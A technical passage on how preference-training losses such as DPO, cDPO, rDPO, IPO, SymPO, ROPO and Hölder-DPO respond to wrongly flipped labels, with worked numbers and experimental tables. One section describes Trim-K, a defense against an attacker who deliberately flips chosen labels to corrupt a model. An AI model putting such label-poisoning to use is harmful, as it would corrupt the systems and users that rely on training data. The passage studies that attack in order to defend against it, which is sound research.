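Many training runs use *gradient clipping*, which usually scales down the gradient of a whole batch if it exceeds a set length. Every pair's pull shrinks by the same factor, so if flipped pairs supply 98% of the pull in a batch before clipping, they still supply 98% afterward. Clipping does keep one flipped pair at z = −5 under the exponential loss, with a pull of 148, from badly damaging the model in a single step. It also protects mildly against wrong labels over many batches, because it scales down batches with strongly contradicted labels the most. However, the correct labels in those batches lose influence too.

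Clipping each pair separately has a larger effect. If ∇z has the same length for every pair, capping the exponential loss's pull at 1 lowers the flipped pairs' share at m = 3 from 98% to 69%, the same share as under the logistic loss. This cap has no effect on the logistic loss, whose pull never exceeds 1. A cap stops the pull from growing in the left tail but does not make it shrink toward zero there.

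Clipping can also apply to a model's outputs. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the size of an image classifier's outputs, which caps the cross-entropy loss. This raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, when the label errors depended on the image. If a preference margin were clipped at ±3, labels would have no pull outside that range, so any label the model firmly contradicted, right or wrong, would no longer affect training.

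### Memorizing the wrong labels

The balance at m = 2.20 assumes that the model can't treat flipped pairs differently from the others, but a large network can. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. It first learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabeled images, and later memorized the wrong labels.

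They proved that a linear classifier does the same on two clusters of points when it has nearly as many features as examples. Early in training, all examples pull about equally, so the gradient mostly follows the correct labels, which are the majority. Then the pull of the correctly labeled examples shrinks and that of the mislabeled ones grows. By this time, the gradient also has components in directions unrelated to the real difference between the clusters, and with enough features, there are enough of these directions to fit every wrong label.

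DPO has the same early dynamics because it uses the two-class version of the same loss and starts with equal pulls. Whether the model later memorizes the wrong labels depends on its size, the number of passes over the data, and how much the pairs have in common, so an experiment on images can't show whether it will.

The left tail controls how fast the model memorizes a wrong label. Suppose a flipped pair has some features that no other pair shares, and what the model learned from the other pairs holds the flipped pair's margin at −3. Only the pair's own pull can raise the margin, at a speed proportional to pull(z). This speed determines how long the margin takes to return to zero, where the model is about to accept the wrong label. One unit of time is how long the margin would take to move by 1 if it kept the speed it has at z = 0.

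| Loss | From −3 to 0 | From −5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Logistic | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Hinge | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Savage | 3.9 | 21 |
| Sigmoid | 6.5 | 40 |

Under the exponential loss, the starting point hardly affects how long the model takes to fit a wrong label, because the pull is so strong far out in the tail. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair that starts at −5 takes 40 times as long to fit as under the exponential loss. The model still fits it eventually, so a fading tail protects a model with this much freedom only if training stops before then. The fading tail also delays learning from correct labels that the model currently gets wrong.

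Under the logistic loss, a memorized label's pull starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 as the model learns from the other pairs, and falls back through 0.5 as the model fits the wrong label. After that, the right tail of the loss determines the pull.

### When the model fits every label

Once a model fits all its labels, including the wrong ones, no margin is negative, so the left tail of the loss has no effect. The exponential and logistic losses have almost the same right tail, and their pulls differ by about 5% at z = 3 and by less than 1% at z = 5.

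Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the two losses end up in the same place. They studied linear models on data that such a model can classify perfectly. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t

where ŵ is the *maximum-margin* solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The weights grow forever, but their direction settles. When all margins are large, the pull falls off so steeply that only the examples with the smallest margins still count. The direction therefore depends only on these examples, and on nothing in the loss except its exponential right tail.

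Flipped pairs are likely to be among those that pull hardest late in training. Suppose 100 pairs share one feature that always favors the better response, and each pair also has an equally large feature of its own. With 10 labels flipped, the maximum-margin solution puts a weight of 0.79 on the shared feature. To reach a margin of 1, a correctly labeled pair gets 0.79 from the shared feature and 0.21 from its own. A flipped pair gets −0.79 from the shared feature, so its own feature must supply 1.79. Only a pair's own pull can increase the weight on its own feature, so late in training a flipped pair pulls 8.6 times as hard as a correct one. The 10 flipped pairs supply 49% of the total pull under both the exponential and logistic losses.

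In this example, the flipped labels do little damage to the model's rankings of new pairs. These pairs have only the shared feature, whose weight would have been 0.99 without any flips, so the model still ranks them correctly. The damage would be greater if new pairs also had the features that the model used to memorize the flipped pairs.

The theorem doesn't cover the sigmoid and Savage losses because it requires a slope that doesn't vanish in the left tail. Without that, training can stall while the model still contradicts some labels. If training did get every margin above zero and rising, the argument about the smallest margins would apply, because these losses also have exponential right tails. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* extends the result to linear networks of any depth and a large family of right tails, but finds that it fails for heavier ones.

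Preference training may never get close to the maximum-margin direction. The distance to it shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance means squaring t. In one of Soudry and colleagues' examples, Adam also reached a different direction from gradient descent, and language models are normally trained with Adam or something similar. The result therefore gives only a reason to expect the exponential and logistic losses to grow more alike late in training.

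Growing margins can also make validation loss a misleading guide to when to stop training, because they increase the loss on every remaining mistake. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image network for 4,000 passes over the data, its validation error fell from 12.4% at pass 50 to 8.9% at the end, while its validation loss more than doubled. Wrong labels in a preference validation set also make the loss rise as margins grow. If 10% of the held-out labels are flipped, a model that ranks every pair correctly with margin m has an average logistic loss of 0.33 at m = 2.2 and 1.0 at m = 10, though its rankings are identical.

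### Labels that look unanimous

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with growing margins in DPO. If every label on a pair favors response A over response B, the margin that minimizes the logistic loss is infinite. The trained model then never produces B, however large β is, so the term that should keep it near the reference model has no effect.

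The margin can go to infinity even when people disagree, because the labels collected for a pair may still all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels all agree 52% of the time. With only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and in this example there is a 20% chance that the label sends the margin to infinity in the minority's direction. More generally, DPO drives the probability of any response that never wins a comparison towards zero. If each response appears in only one pair, that includes every rejected response, and when the label is flipped, the rejected response is the better one.

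Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method is less prone to this. A reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but developers regularize it and it stays underfitted, so the second stage uses finite rewards. DPO skips the reward model and therefore lacks that protection, though a developer can still stop training early.

Their remedy, IPO, stops the log-ratio difference ρ at 1/β even if the label never varies, because its squared loss is smallest at z = βρ = 1. The hinge loss also stops increasing ρ at that point. In the three-response example that Tang and colleagues later reused, the DPO policy became deterministic at every regularization strength, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference when regularization was strong.

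How much the limit helps depends on β. If the reference model writes two responses equally often, then at z = 1 the trained model writes the chosen one rather than the other with probability σ(1/β). When β is 1, that probability is 73%, so if the label was wrong, the better response still appears 27% of the time. When β is 0.1, it is 99.995%, and the better response almost never appears.

Under DPO, the margin grows toward infinity slowly. For a pair whose margin depends only on its own label, the logistic loss takes the margin past 1 after 1.4 of the time units used above, past 5 after 76, and past 10 after about 11,000. With β = 0.1, the model has almost stopped producing the rejected response by the time the margin reaches 1, where the squared and hinge losses would have stopped increasing it. The right tail therefore makes a real difference to such a pair only when β is larger.

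Tang and colleagues doubt the problem is serious in practice. They say that preferences between responses are almost never deterministic, so losses without a stopping point should behave reasonably well. That is right if the model treats similar pairs alike, because the conflicting labels on those pairs then keep the margins finite. The argument no longer applies if the model memorizes each pair separately.

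## Which preference losses weaken wrong labels, and how do they do it?

Researchers have designed several losses for preference data with wrong labels. Some correct for flipped labels using an estimate of the flip rate ε, and others reduce the influence of any label that conflicts strongly with the model's prediction. Most start from the logistic loss, L(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

### The noise term

The oldest correction comes from Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained reward models for Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a label can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the logistic loss then becomes very large. Random answers put a floor under that probability. With a flip rate of ε, the loss is

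φ(z) = −log((1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z))

Krause and Singer also used this loss for boosting. A random answer is wrong half the time, so if 10% of answers are random, ε = 0.05.

The formula weighs two explanations for a surprising label: either the model is wrong about the pair, or someone flipped the label. Bayes's rule gives the probability r that the label is unflipped, taking the model's current scores as correct:

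r = (1 − ε)σ(z) / ((1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z))

Differentiating the loss gives a pull of r − σ(z), where r is the probability that the label is correct, given the model's prediction and the flip rate ε. At z = −5, the model gives the label a probability of 0.7%. If 10% of labels are flipped, this one is much more likely to be flipped than correct, so r is only 5.7% and the pull is 0.05. If 5% are flipped, the pull is 0.11. When ε is 0.1, the pull is largest at z = −1.1 and approaches zero for very negative or very positive z.

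If ε is right, this loss also recovers how people split before the flips. On a 60/40 pair with 10% flips, 58% of the labels favor response A. The loss is lowest when 0.1 + 0.8σ(z) = 0.58, so σ(z) = 0.6. Its drawbacks are that it isn't convex and that someone has to supply ε.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate is a crude assumption, since annotators presumably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the noise term but give every pair its own ε. They call the method FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO). In their notation, the pull is DPO's pull multiplied by

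(1 − 2ε)σ(z) / ((1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε)

A small logistic regression estimates the flip rate ε from six features of the pair: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and DPO rewards. Training starts with a warm-up, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. It then alternates between updating the flip-rate estimates and the language model.

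When the estimate ε for a pair reaches 0.5, its pull is zero. Above 0.5 the pull turns negative, so the model learns the opposite of the label. For example, at z = 0 and ε = 0.7, the pull is −0.2. This can correct a mislabeled pair instead of ignoring it, but a bad estimate can also reverse a correct label.

FA-DPO uses the absolute values of all the differences, so the estimated flip rate is the same whichever response the annotator chose. It can therefore learn that annotators make more errors when lengths differ greatly, but not that they wrongly favor the longer response. Xu and colleagues also interpret a flip rate of 0.5 as a sign of an inherently ambiguous preference. A contested pair with that estimate has no influence on the model, even though neither label is an error.

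### cDPO and rDPO

Eric Mitchell proposed *conservative DPO* (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each label as if it were wrong with probability ε:

φ(z) = (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives cDPO from the noise term by replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of two logarithms, which gives an upper bound on the noise term's loss. This replacement removes the protection in the left tail. With ε = 0.1, the noise term's loss never exceeds 2.3, while cDPO's loss is 4.5 at z = −5 and keeps rising as z falls.

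Their own method, *robust DPO* (rDPO), subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

φ(z) = ((1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

The next table compares the four losses at ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Pull | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 | Left tail | Right tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−z) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | levels off at 1 | fades to 0 |
| Noise term | r − σ(z) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.006 | fades to 0 | fades to 0 |
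| cDPO | σ(−z) − ε | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.093 | levels off at 0.9 | levels off at −0.1 |
| rDPO | σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 | levels off at 1.125 | levels off at 0.125 |

cDPO barely weakens a label that the model contradicts. Its main effect is in the right tail, where the pull reaches zero at z = 2.20 and then turns negative. A single wrong label can no longer push a margin to infinity, so cDPO limits the damage when a model memorizes its labels one by one.

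But cDPO adds to the effect of flips on the best margin instead of undoing it. Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, its loss equals L(z) + εz, which is also DPO's expected loss when correct labels are flipped at random with probability ε. If 10% of the labels are already wrong, cDPO with ε = 0.1 is equivalent to DPO with 18% of the labels flipped, and the best margin for a unanimous pair falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

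The same substitution turns rDPO's loss into L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). The second term rewards a larger margin, which cDPO penalizes, and cancels the effect of flipped labels on average.

### Why a steeper left tail can still be unbiased

rDPO gives both flipped and correct labels a stronger pull than DPO does. This can still make the model more resistant to flips, because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

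Suppose a pair appears ten times in the data, once with a flipped label, and the model scores the better response 5 higher. Under DPO, the nine correct labels pull the score difference up with a total of 0.06 and the flipped label pulls it down with 0.99, so the net pull is in the wrong direction. Under rDPO, the correct labels pull up with a total of 1.185 and the flipped label pulls down with 1.118. This leaves a net upward pull of 0.067, the same as ten correct labels would give under DPO.

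Random flips add εz to the expected DPO loss. They also multiply the average of rDPO's extra term, −εz/(1 − 2ε), by 1 − 2ε, which leaves −εz. The two cancel at every margin z, so rDPO's expected loss on noisy labels equals DPO's loss on clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss *unbiased* for this reason.

They criticize the noise term for lacking this property, but their objection is about the value of the loss, not where its minimum lies. With the correct ε, the noise term and rDPO are minimized at the same margin on any single pair, though at z = −5 the noise term's pull is 0.05 and rDPO's is 1.12.

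rDPO's loss matches the clean-label loss only on average, and the correction makes its gradients more variable. For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. To reach a given accuracy, rDPO therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

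The averaging also requires several labels for each pair, or a model that treats similar pairs alike. If a model can set each pair's margin from one label, rDPO is more dangerous than DPO because its loss has no lower bound and its pull never falls below 0.125. In that case, rDPO moves the margin from 0 to 10 about 350 times as fast as DPO does, whether the label is right or wrong.

rDPO also needs the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows it, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Overestimating it is risky. If no labels are flipped and the developer sets ε to 0.1, the best margin for a 95/5 pair becomes infinite. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO is noise-tolerant only when ε matches the actual share of flips, and cDPO only when ε is 0.5. At that setting, cDPO's loss is the same whichever response has the label, so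 the model learns nothing from the labels at all.

The two formulas differ mainly by a sign, and later papers have mixed them up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints cDPO's loss as the definition of rDPO. It also compares rDPO to label smoothing, which holds large margins back, although rDPO pushes them further. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) makes the reverse mistake in a table, giving cDPO rDPO's minus sign. Code written from either misprinted formula would reverse the intended behavior at large positive margins.

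### SymPO and one-sided noise

SymPO, a method from Nishimori and colleagues, works without an estimate of the flip rate. It applies a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss, to DPO's margin z. The sigmoid loss's gradient has magnitude σ(z)σ(−z), which approaches zero as z becomes very positive or very negative. Uniform random flips don't move the minimum of a symmetric loss, so the developer needs to know only that most labels are right.

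Real errors may be one-sided, however. Suppose annotators who can't decide tend to mark the first response. They will rarely mislabel a pair when the first response is better, but often will when the second is better. In ordinary classification, unequal error rates are harder to handle than a single rate. Nishimori and colleagues prove that unequal rates in preference data can be converted into a single rate.

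The proof relies on the fact that the loss doesn't depend on the order of the two responses. Let g be the score of the first response minus that of the second, and let y be +1 if the label favors the first and −1 if it favors the second. The margin is z = y·g. Swapping the responses changes the sign of both g and y, so z stays the same. If we flip a coin for each pair and swap its responses on heads, no pair's loss changes, but the better response now comes first with probability 1/2.

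Let π be the share of pairs whose first response was better before the exchange, with a flip rate of ε₁, and let ε₂ be the flip rate for the others. After the coin tosses, pairs from both groups appear equally often in either order. The flip rate is therefore the same for both labels:

ε = πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

In the paper's illustration, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators never mislabel those pairs, but they mislabel half of the rest. The overall mislabeling rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

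This result equalizes the flip rates between the two labels, but not between different kinds of pairs. Those rates are equal only if the position of the better response doesn't depend on the pair's content. The illustration doesn't meet this condition, because each response is a random number, the larger number is better, and the first tends to be larger. When the gap is wide, the first number is almost always the better one, so flips are rare. When the two numbers are nearly equal, either order is about as likely, and the flip rate is close to 25%. The 10% is an average over pairs with different gaps.

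A symmetric loss would then give close pairs about half their proper weight relative to pairs with wide gaps. The ranking may stay the same, but the proof for uniform flips no longer guarantees it. Shuffling the two responses before annotators see them would remove the problem for biases that depend on position.

### Losses with a partly damped left tail

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, mixes the sigmoid loss with the logistic loss instead of relying on the sigmoid loss alone. Its pull is

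4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−z) × (1 + ασ(z))

The constant in front makes the largest pull equal to 1, and α sets how much the sigmoid part dominates. The main experiments use α = 14, which makes the pull almost 1 at z = 0 and 0.27 at z = −5. As z falls further, the pull levels off at about 0.25 because the logistic part never fades. A label the model firmly contradicts therefore keeps about a quarter of the weight of one the model is undecided about.

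ROPO removes most of the remaining influence of wrong labels by dropping the pairs with the highest losses after a round of training, then training the model again on the rest. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding 20% of pairs. Dropping the highest-loss pairs follows from an optimization problem in which every pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to a fixed number. The total weighted loss is lowest when the pairs with the smallest losses have weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

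They argue that the sigmoid loss is much better than DPO's loss at separating flipped pairs from correct ones before training has finished. In one of their examples, the flip rate is 30% and people split 60/40. DPO's loss is guaranteed to separate a flipped pair from a correct one only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, compared with 50 points for the sigmoid loss.

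The advantage must come from the model that each loss trains, not from how the loss sorts the pairs. Both losses fall steadily as z rises, so for any given model they put the pairs in the same order and discard the same 20%. The sigmoid loss pushes its model towards certainty on a 60/40 pair, which leaves a much larger gap between a correct label and a flipped one.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, adapt a loss from computer vision. The original *focal loss* makes a classifier concentrate on examples it gets wrong, and FocalPO does the opposite. With p = σ(z), the model's probability for the label, the loss and its pull are

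φ(z) = −pᵞ log p

pull = σ(−z) × pᵞ × (1 + γ log p)

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05 for every model, which makes the damping mild. The pull is 0.47 at z = 0 and 0.58 at z = −5, so a label the model firmly contradicts still has more weight than one it is undecided about. Under their formula, the pull peaks at about z = −2.2 for this γ, although they describe the curve as a bell with its peak close to zero. Below z = −20 the pull turns negative and pushes the model further from the label, but few pairs are likely to have margins that low.

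Fujisawa and colleagues want the influence of a flipped label to vanish completely as the model contradicts it more strongly. Robust statistics calls this the *redescending* property. DPO is equivalent to matching the distribution of the labels under a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to unlikely data. Hölder-DPO replaces it with a family of divergences that are less sensitive. A label's contribution to the gradient is then DPO's pull multiplied by σ(z)ᵞ:

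σ(−z) × σ(z)ᵞ

Setting γ to 0 gives DPO, and setting it to 1 gives the pull of the sigmoid loss. Fujisawa and colleagues present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with the redescending property. They compare it with DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and one other variant, but not with the noise term, which is eight years older and also has a pull that fades to zero.

| Method | Setting | Pull at −5 | Pull at 0 | Pull at −5 ÷ pull at 0 | Left tail | Chosen in advance |
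|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | – | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.03 | fades to 0 | the symmetric loss |
| Hölder-DPO | γ = 0.5, as an example | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.23 | fades to 0 | γ |
| ROPO | α = 14 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | levels off at 0.25 | α and the share to discard |
| FocalPO | γ = 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.2 | declines slowly, then turns negative | γ |
| DPO | – | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 | levels off at 1 | – |

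Hölder-DPO doesn't need the flip rate, and Fujisawa and colleagues use the trained model to estimate it and to find the mislabeled pairs. This assumes that σ(z)ᵞ under the correct model averages close to zero over the flipped pairs, which means that nearly every flipped label has a very low probability. The assumption is reasonable when an annotator clicks the wrong button and one answer is plainly better, but it fails for a flip on a 60/40 pair, where the correct model still gives the flipped label a probability of 40%. Such a flip gets almost the same weight as an honest minority vote, and the model's probabilities can't be used to distinguish the two.

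### Removing pairs that an attacker could exploit

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to corrupt a model by choosing up to K labels to flip, rather than flipping them at random. Flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient of a log-linear model by a fixed amount, so they score each pair by the size of that shift. Their defense, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains ordinary DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps all pairs but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

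Trim-K computes its score without using the label and does not identify which labels were flipped. The defender only needs to know an upper limit on the number of flips.

The drawback is that Trim-K removes the pairs the model could learn the most from. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pairs, of which 50 have a score of 0.2 and the rest have a score of 0.05. An attacker who flips 50 labels can shift DPO's average gradient by up to 0.01. After Trim-K removes the 50 high-scoring pairs, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.0026. But removing those pairs also changes the gradient, and Yang and colleagues' simplest formula guarantees only that this change is at most 0.0125.

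This formula never gives a better total than the corresponding limit for undefended DPO, because the possible harm from removing the pairs includes everything an attacker could have done with them. Trim-K is therefore worth using only if the model can learn roughly the same things from the remaining pairs as from the removed ones. Yang and colleagues' sharper bound accounts for this, but it depends on the clean labels, which the defender doesn't have.

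### Is a contradicted label wrong, or only hard?

All the losses with a damped left tail weight a label by how strongly the model contradicts it. They therefore cannot distinguish a correct label on a pair that the model gets badly wrong from a misclick on an easy pair.

In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this danger in classifiers trained to score positive examples above negative ones, where every positive-negative pair acts like a preference pair. By *corrective power* they mean that the worst-ranked pairs should produce the strongest and most reliable corrections. Training can enter regions where many pairs are badly misranked but their gradients nearly cancel or have little weight. Escaping then depends on random variation between batches, which can also become very small in the direction that would fix those pairs. In a simulation,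 76% of runs escaped with the usual variation, but only 3% did with reduced variation.

They favor the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)². The size of its gradient grows as the margin z falls and is zero once z passes 1. The logistic loss's gradient levels off in the left tail, so a terrible mistake gets hardly more weight than a bad one. The next table shows the AUC, in percent, of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on two tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Some runs used the pairwise loss from the beginning, and others warmed up with cross-entropy training.

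| Loss | ANLI, no warm-up | ANLI, warm-up | SNLI, no warm-up | SNLI, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 70.9 | 83.2 | 80.6 | 94.7 |
| Logistic | 77.8 | 83.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| Exponential | 79.0 | 83.4 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Squared hinge | 86.9 | 86.5 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

Without a warm-up, the squared hinge loss led the logistic loss by nine points on ANLI and by more than five on SNLI. Steepness alone doesn't explain this, because the exponential loss has the steepest left tail and did no better overall than the logistic loss. Chen and colleagues didn't flip labels or test any loss whose gradient shrinks in the left tail. Their results show that a strong response to severe errors can help when the labels are good.

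The warm-up shrank the gaps to between two and four points. DPO also starts from a trained model, and all its margins are zero at first, so it should have fewer severe errors to correct than a classifier that starts badly. This weakens the objection for preference training but doesn't remove it, because a model can still become confidently wrong about some pairs while it learns from others.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) object to bounded losses on theoretical grounds. They ask what a low training loss guarantees about the share of pairs a model ranks wrongly. Their losses require the better response to win by a set lead, so a pair with margin z has a penalty of φ(z − lead). Every misranked pair has a penalty of at least φ(−lead), so the share of misranked pairs is at most the average penalty divided by φ(−lead).

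The guarantee suffers if the model can't produce such a large lead. Suppose the required lead is 10, but the model's scores can never differ by more than 5. Even a model that ranks every pair correctly, with a margin of 5 each time, then has these guarantees:

| Loss | Largest possible share of misranked pairs, lead of 10 |
|---|---|
| Cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − z)³ | 16% |
| Squared hinge | 30% |
| Logistic | 50% |
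| Sigmoid | 99% |

Mohri and Zhong say that losses with "heavier tails", meaning a steeper left tail, give better guarantees. The sigmoid loss does badly because it is almost flat there, so a pair that misses the required lead by 5 has nearly the same penalty as one that misses it by 10. Their argument covers the family of bounded losses (1 − σ(z)^q)/q, whose pull, σ(−z)σ(z)^q, is also the factor in Hölder-DPO.

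These percentages are limits on what can be proved from the training loss, and the model in the example makes no mistakes. They also depend heavily on the required lead. With a lead of 1 instead of 10, the guarantee is 1.4% for the logistic loss and 2.5% for the sigmoid loss. Mohri and Zhong say the problem is negligible for models whose scores can grow without limit, as a language model's can, but they expect it to matter when developers fine-tune only a small part of the network. They acknowledge that bounded losses may resist wrong labels, an effect their guarantees don't include.

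Damping should help when the model's own error rate is below the flip rate and hurt when it is above. Suppose 10% of the labels on 1,000 pairs are flipped and the model firmly ranks every pair, getting 50 of them wrong. It contradicts 95 flipped labels on the pairs it ranks correctly and 45 correct labels on the others. About two thirds of the labels it contradicts are wrong, so damping them makes sense. If the model instead gets 200 pairs wrong, it contradicts 80 flipped labels and 180 correct ones, and damping them does more harm than good.

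The noise term makes this trade-off explicit, since its effect on training depends on the probability that the label is unflipped. But it computes that probability from the model's confidence, so it too will discount good labels if the model is overconfident. Warm-up periods, such as the one in FA-DPO, help by letting the model improve before the method starts to discount labels. Starting with every margin at zero, as DPO does, has a similar effect.

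Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO rarely corrected pairs that the model had misranked before training, even though its gradient gives those pairs the most weight. If a heavy left tail seldom fixes such pairs, damping it loses little. They also tried a loss meant to emphasize misranked pairs, −(1 − p) log p. It did worse than DPO, and FocalPO did better than DPO.

That comparison is fairly indirect, because it mostly tested what happens when pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose influence. The alternative loss raises the pull at z = −5 by only 3%, but it cuts the pull at z = 3 to less than a tenth of DPO's. The finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether those pairs were labeled correctly.

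Liang and colleagues respond to the objection in the design of ROPO. They keep some of the logistic loss partly because its stronger weighting may be useful when the labels are clean. They also worry that discarding pairs could remove whole topics from the training data. For example, a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination could be lost because its label is wrong. For each discarded pair, ROPO therefore samples new responses to the same prompt and pairs them with the two original responses, always marking the original as better. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

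Replacing a discarded pair keeps its prompt, but it doesn't recover the information in a correct label that ROPO discarded by mistake. The new pair with the lowest loss is the one whose label the model already agrees with most, and it may even mark the worse of the two original responses as preferred. If the model consistently favors fluent falsehoods, nearly every label it disagrees with on pairs that include one will be correct, whatever the overall flip rate. ROPO would then discard many of these pairs and replace them with pairs that don't correct the error.

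## What happens when preference labels are flipped in experiments?

Researchers test these losses by reversing a chosen share of the labels in a preference data set and training on the result. The most dramatic results come from images. Nishimori and colleagues paired pictures of handwritten digits and used the digit as the reward, so a 7 should beat a 4. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher:

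| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Some labels were wrong before any flips, because the experimenters drew them at random from the Bradley-Terry model. A 5 beats a 4 in only 73% of such labels. If all digits are equally common, about 8.6% of the labels favor the smaller digit, and flipping 40% raises that share to 41.7%. The other 58.3% are correct, and the logistic loss's accuracy is also 58.3%. At every flip rate, accuracy with the logistic and hinge losses stays within 2.5 points of the share of correct labels. A model that judged each new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair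 would score about the same, so the network had probably memorized its labels.

The ramp and sigmoid losses are symmetric, so random flips don't move the minimum of their expected loss, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The 10,000 pairs, with one label each, give only a rough estimate of the expected loss, and at 40% flips the average signal in the labels is a fifth as strong as without flips. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but its constant pull left it 12 points less accurate than the logistic loss on the unflipped labels, and it matched the logistic loss only at 20% flips.

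### The same losses on a language model

Nishimori and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the chosen responses and then made one pass over 20,000 pairs with each loss. The pairs came from Anthropic HH, in which people compared chatbot replies, or from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's response was more helpful than a reference response. These are the win rates:

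| Method | Anthropic HH, no flips | Anthropic HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO lost about 5 points on each data set, whereas the logistic loss lost 31.5 points on the digits. The sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on Anthropic HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but it already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points without flips, so the flips added only 1.2 and 2.2 points to its lead. The averages cover ten random seeds, but the seeds changed only the sampled responses, so the averages don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

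cDPO and rDPO did no better than DPO, though both used the true flip rate. The paper's appendix misprints both formulas. The printed cDPO would train the model towards the rejected response when there are no flips, and its 84.3% win rate shows that the code didn't do this. The printed rDPO has cDPO's plus sign, and the results don't reveal whether the code has it too, so they are weak evidence against rDPO.

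### Why the image network suffered more

The large fall on images and the small fall on the language model are compatible, because the image network saw every flipped label 100 times, while the language model saw each one once and had much less opportunity to memorize it. Liang and colleagues found that extra passes can hurt when labels are flipped. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO on TL;DR, a data set of summaries of Reddit posts, with 20% of labels flipped, and its win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4% to 39.2% in the same test, but without flips a second pass raised its win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%.

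The models' starting points also differ. The image network learned to rank digits entirely from the labels, so bad labels could ruin that ability completely. The language model could already write useful replies before preference training, so random flips mainly reduce what that training adds. Suppose DPO with clean labels raises a win rate from 75% to 84%. Completely random labels would then leave it at about 75%, provided they did no other damage.

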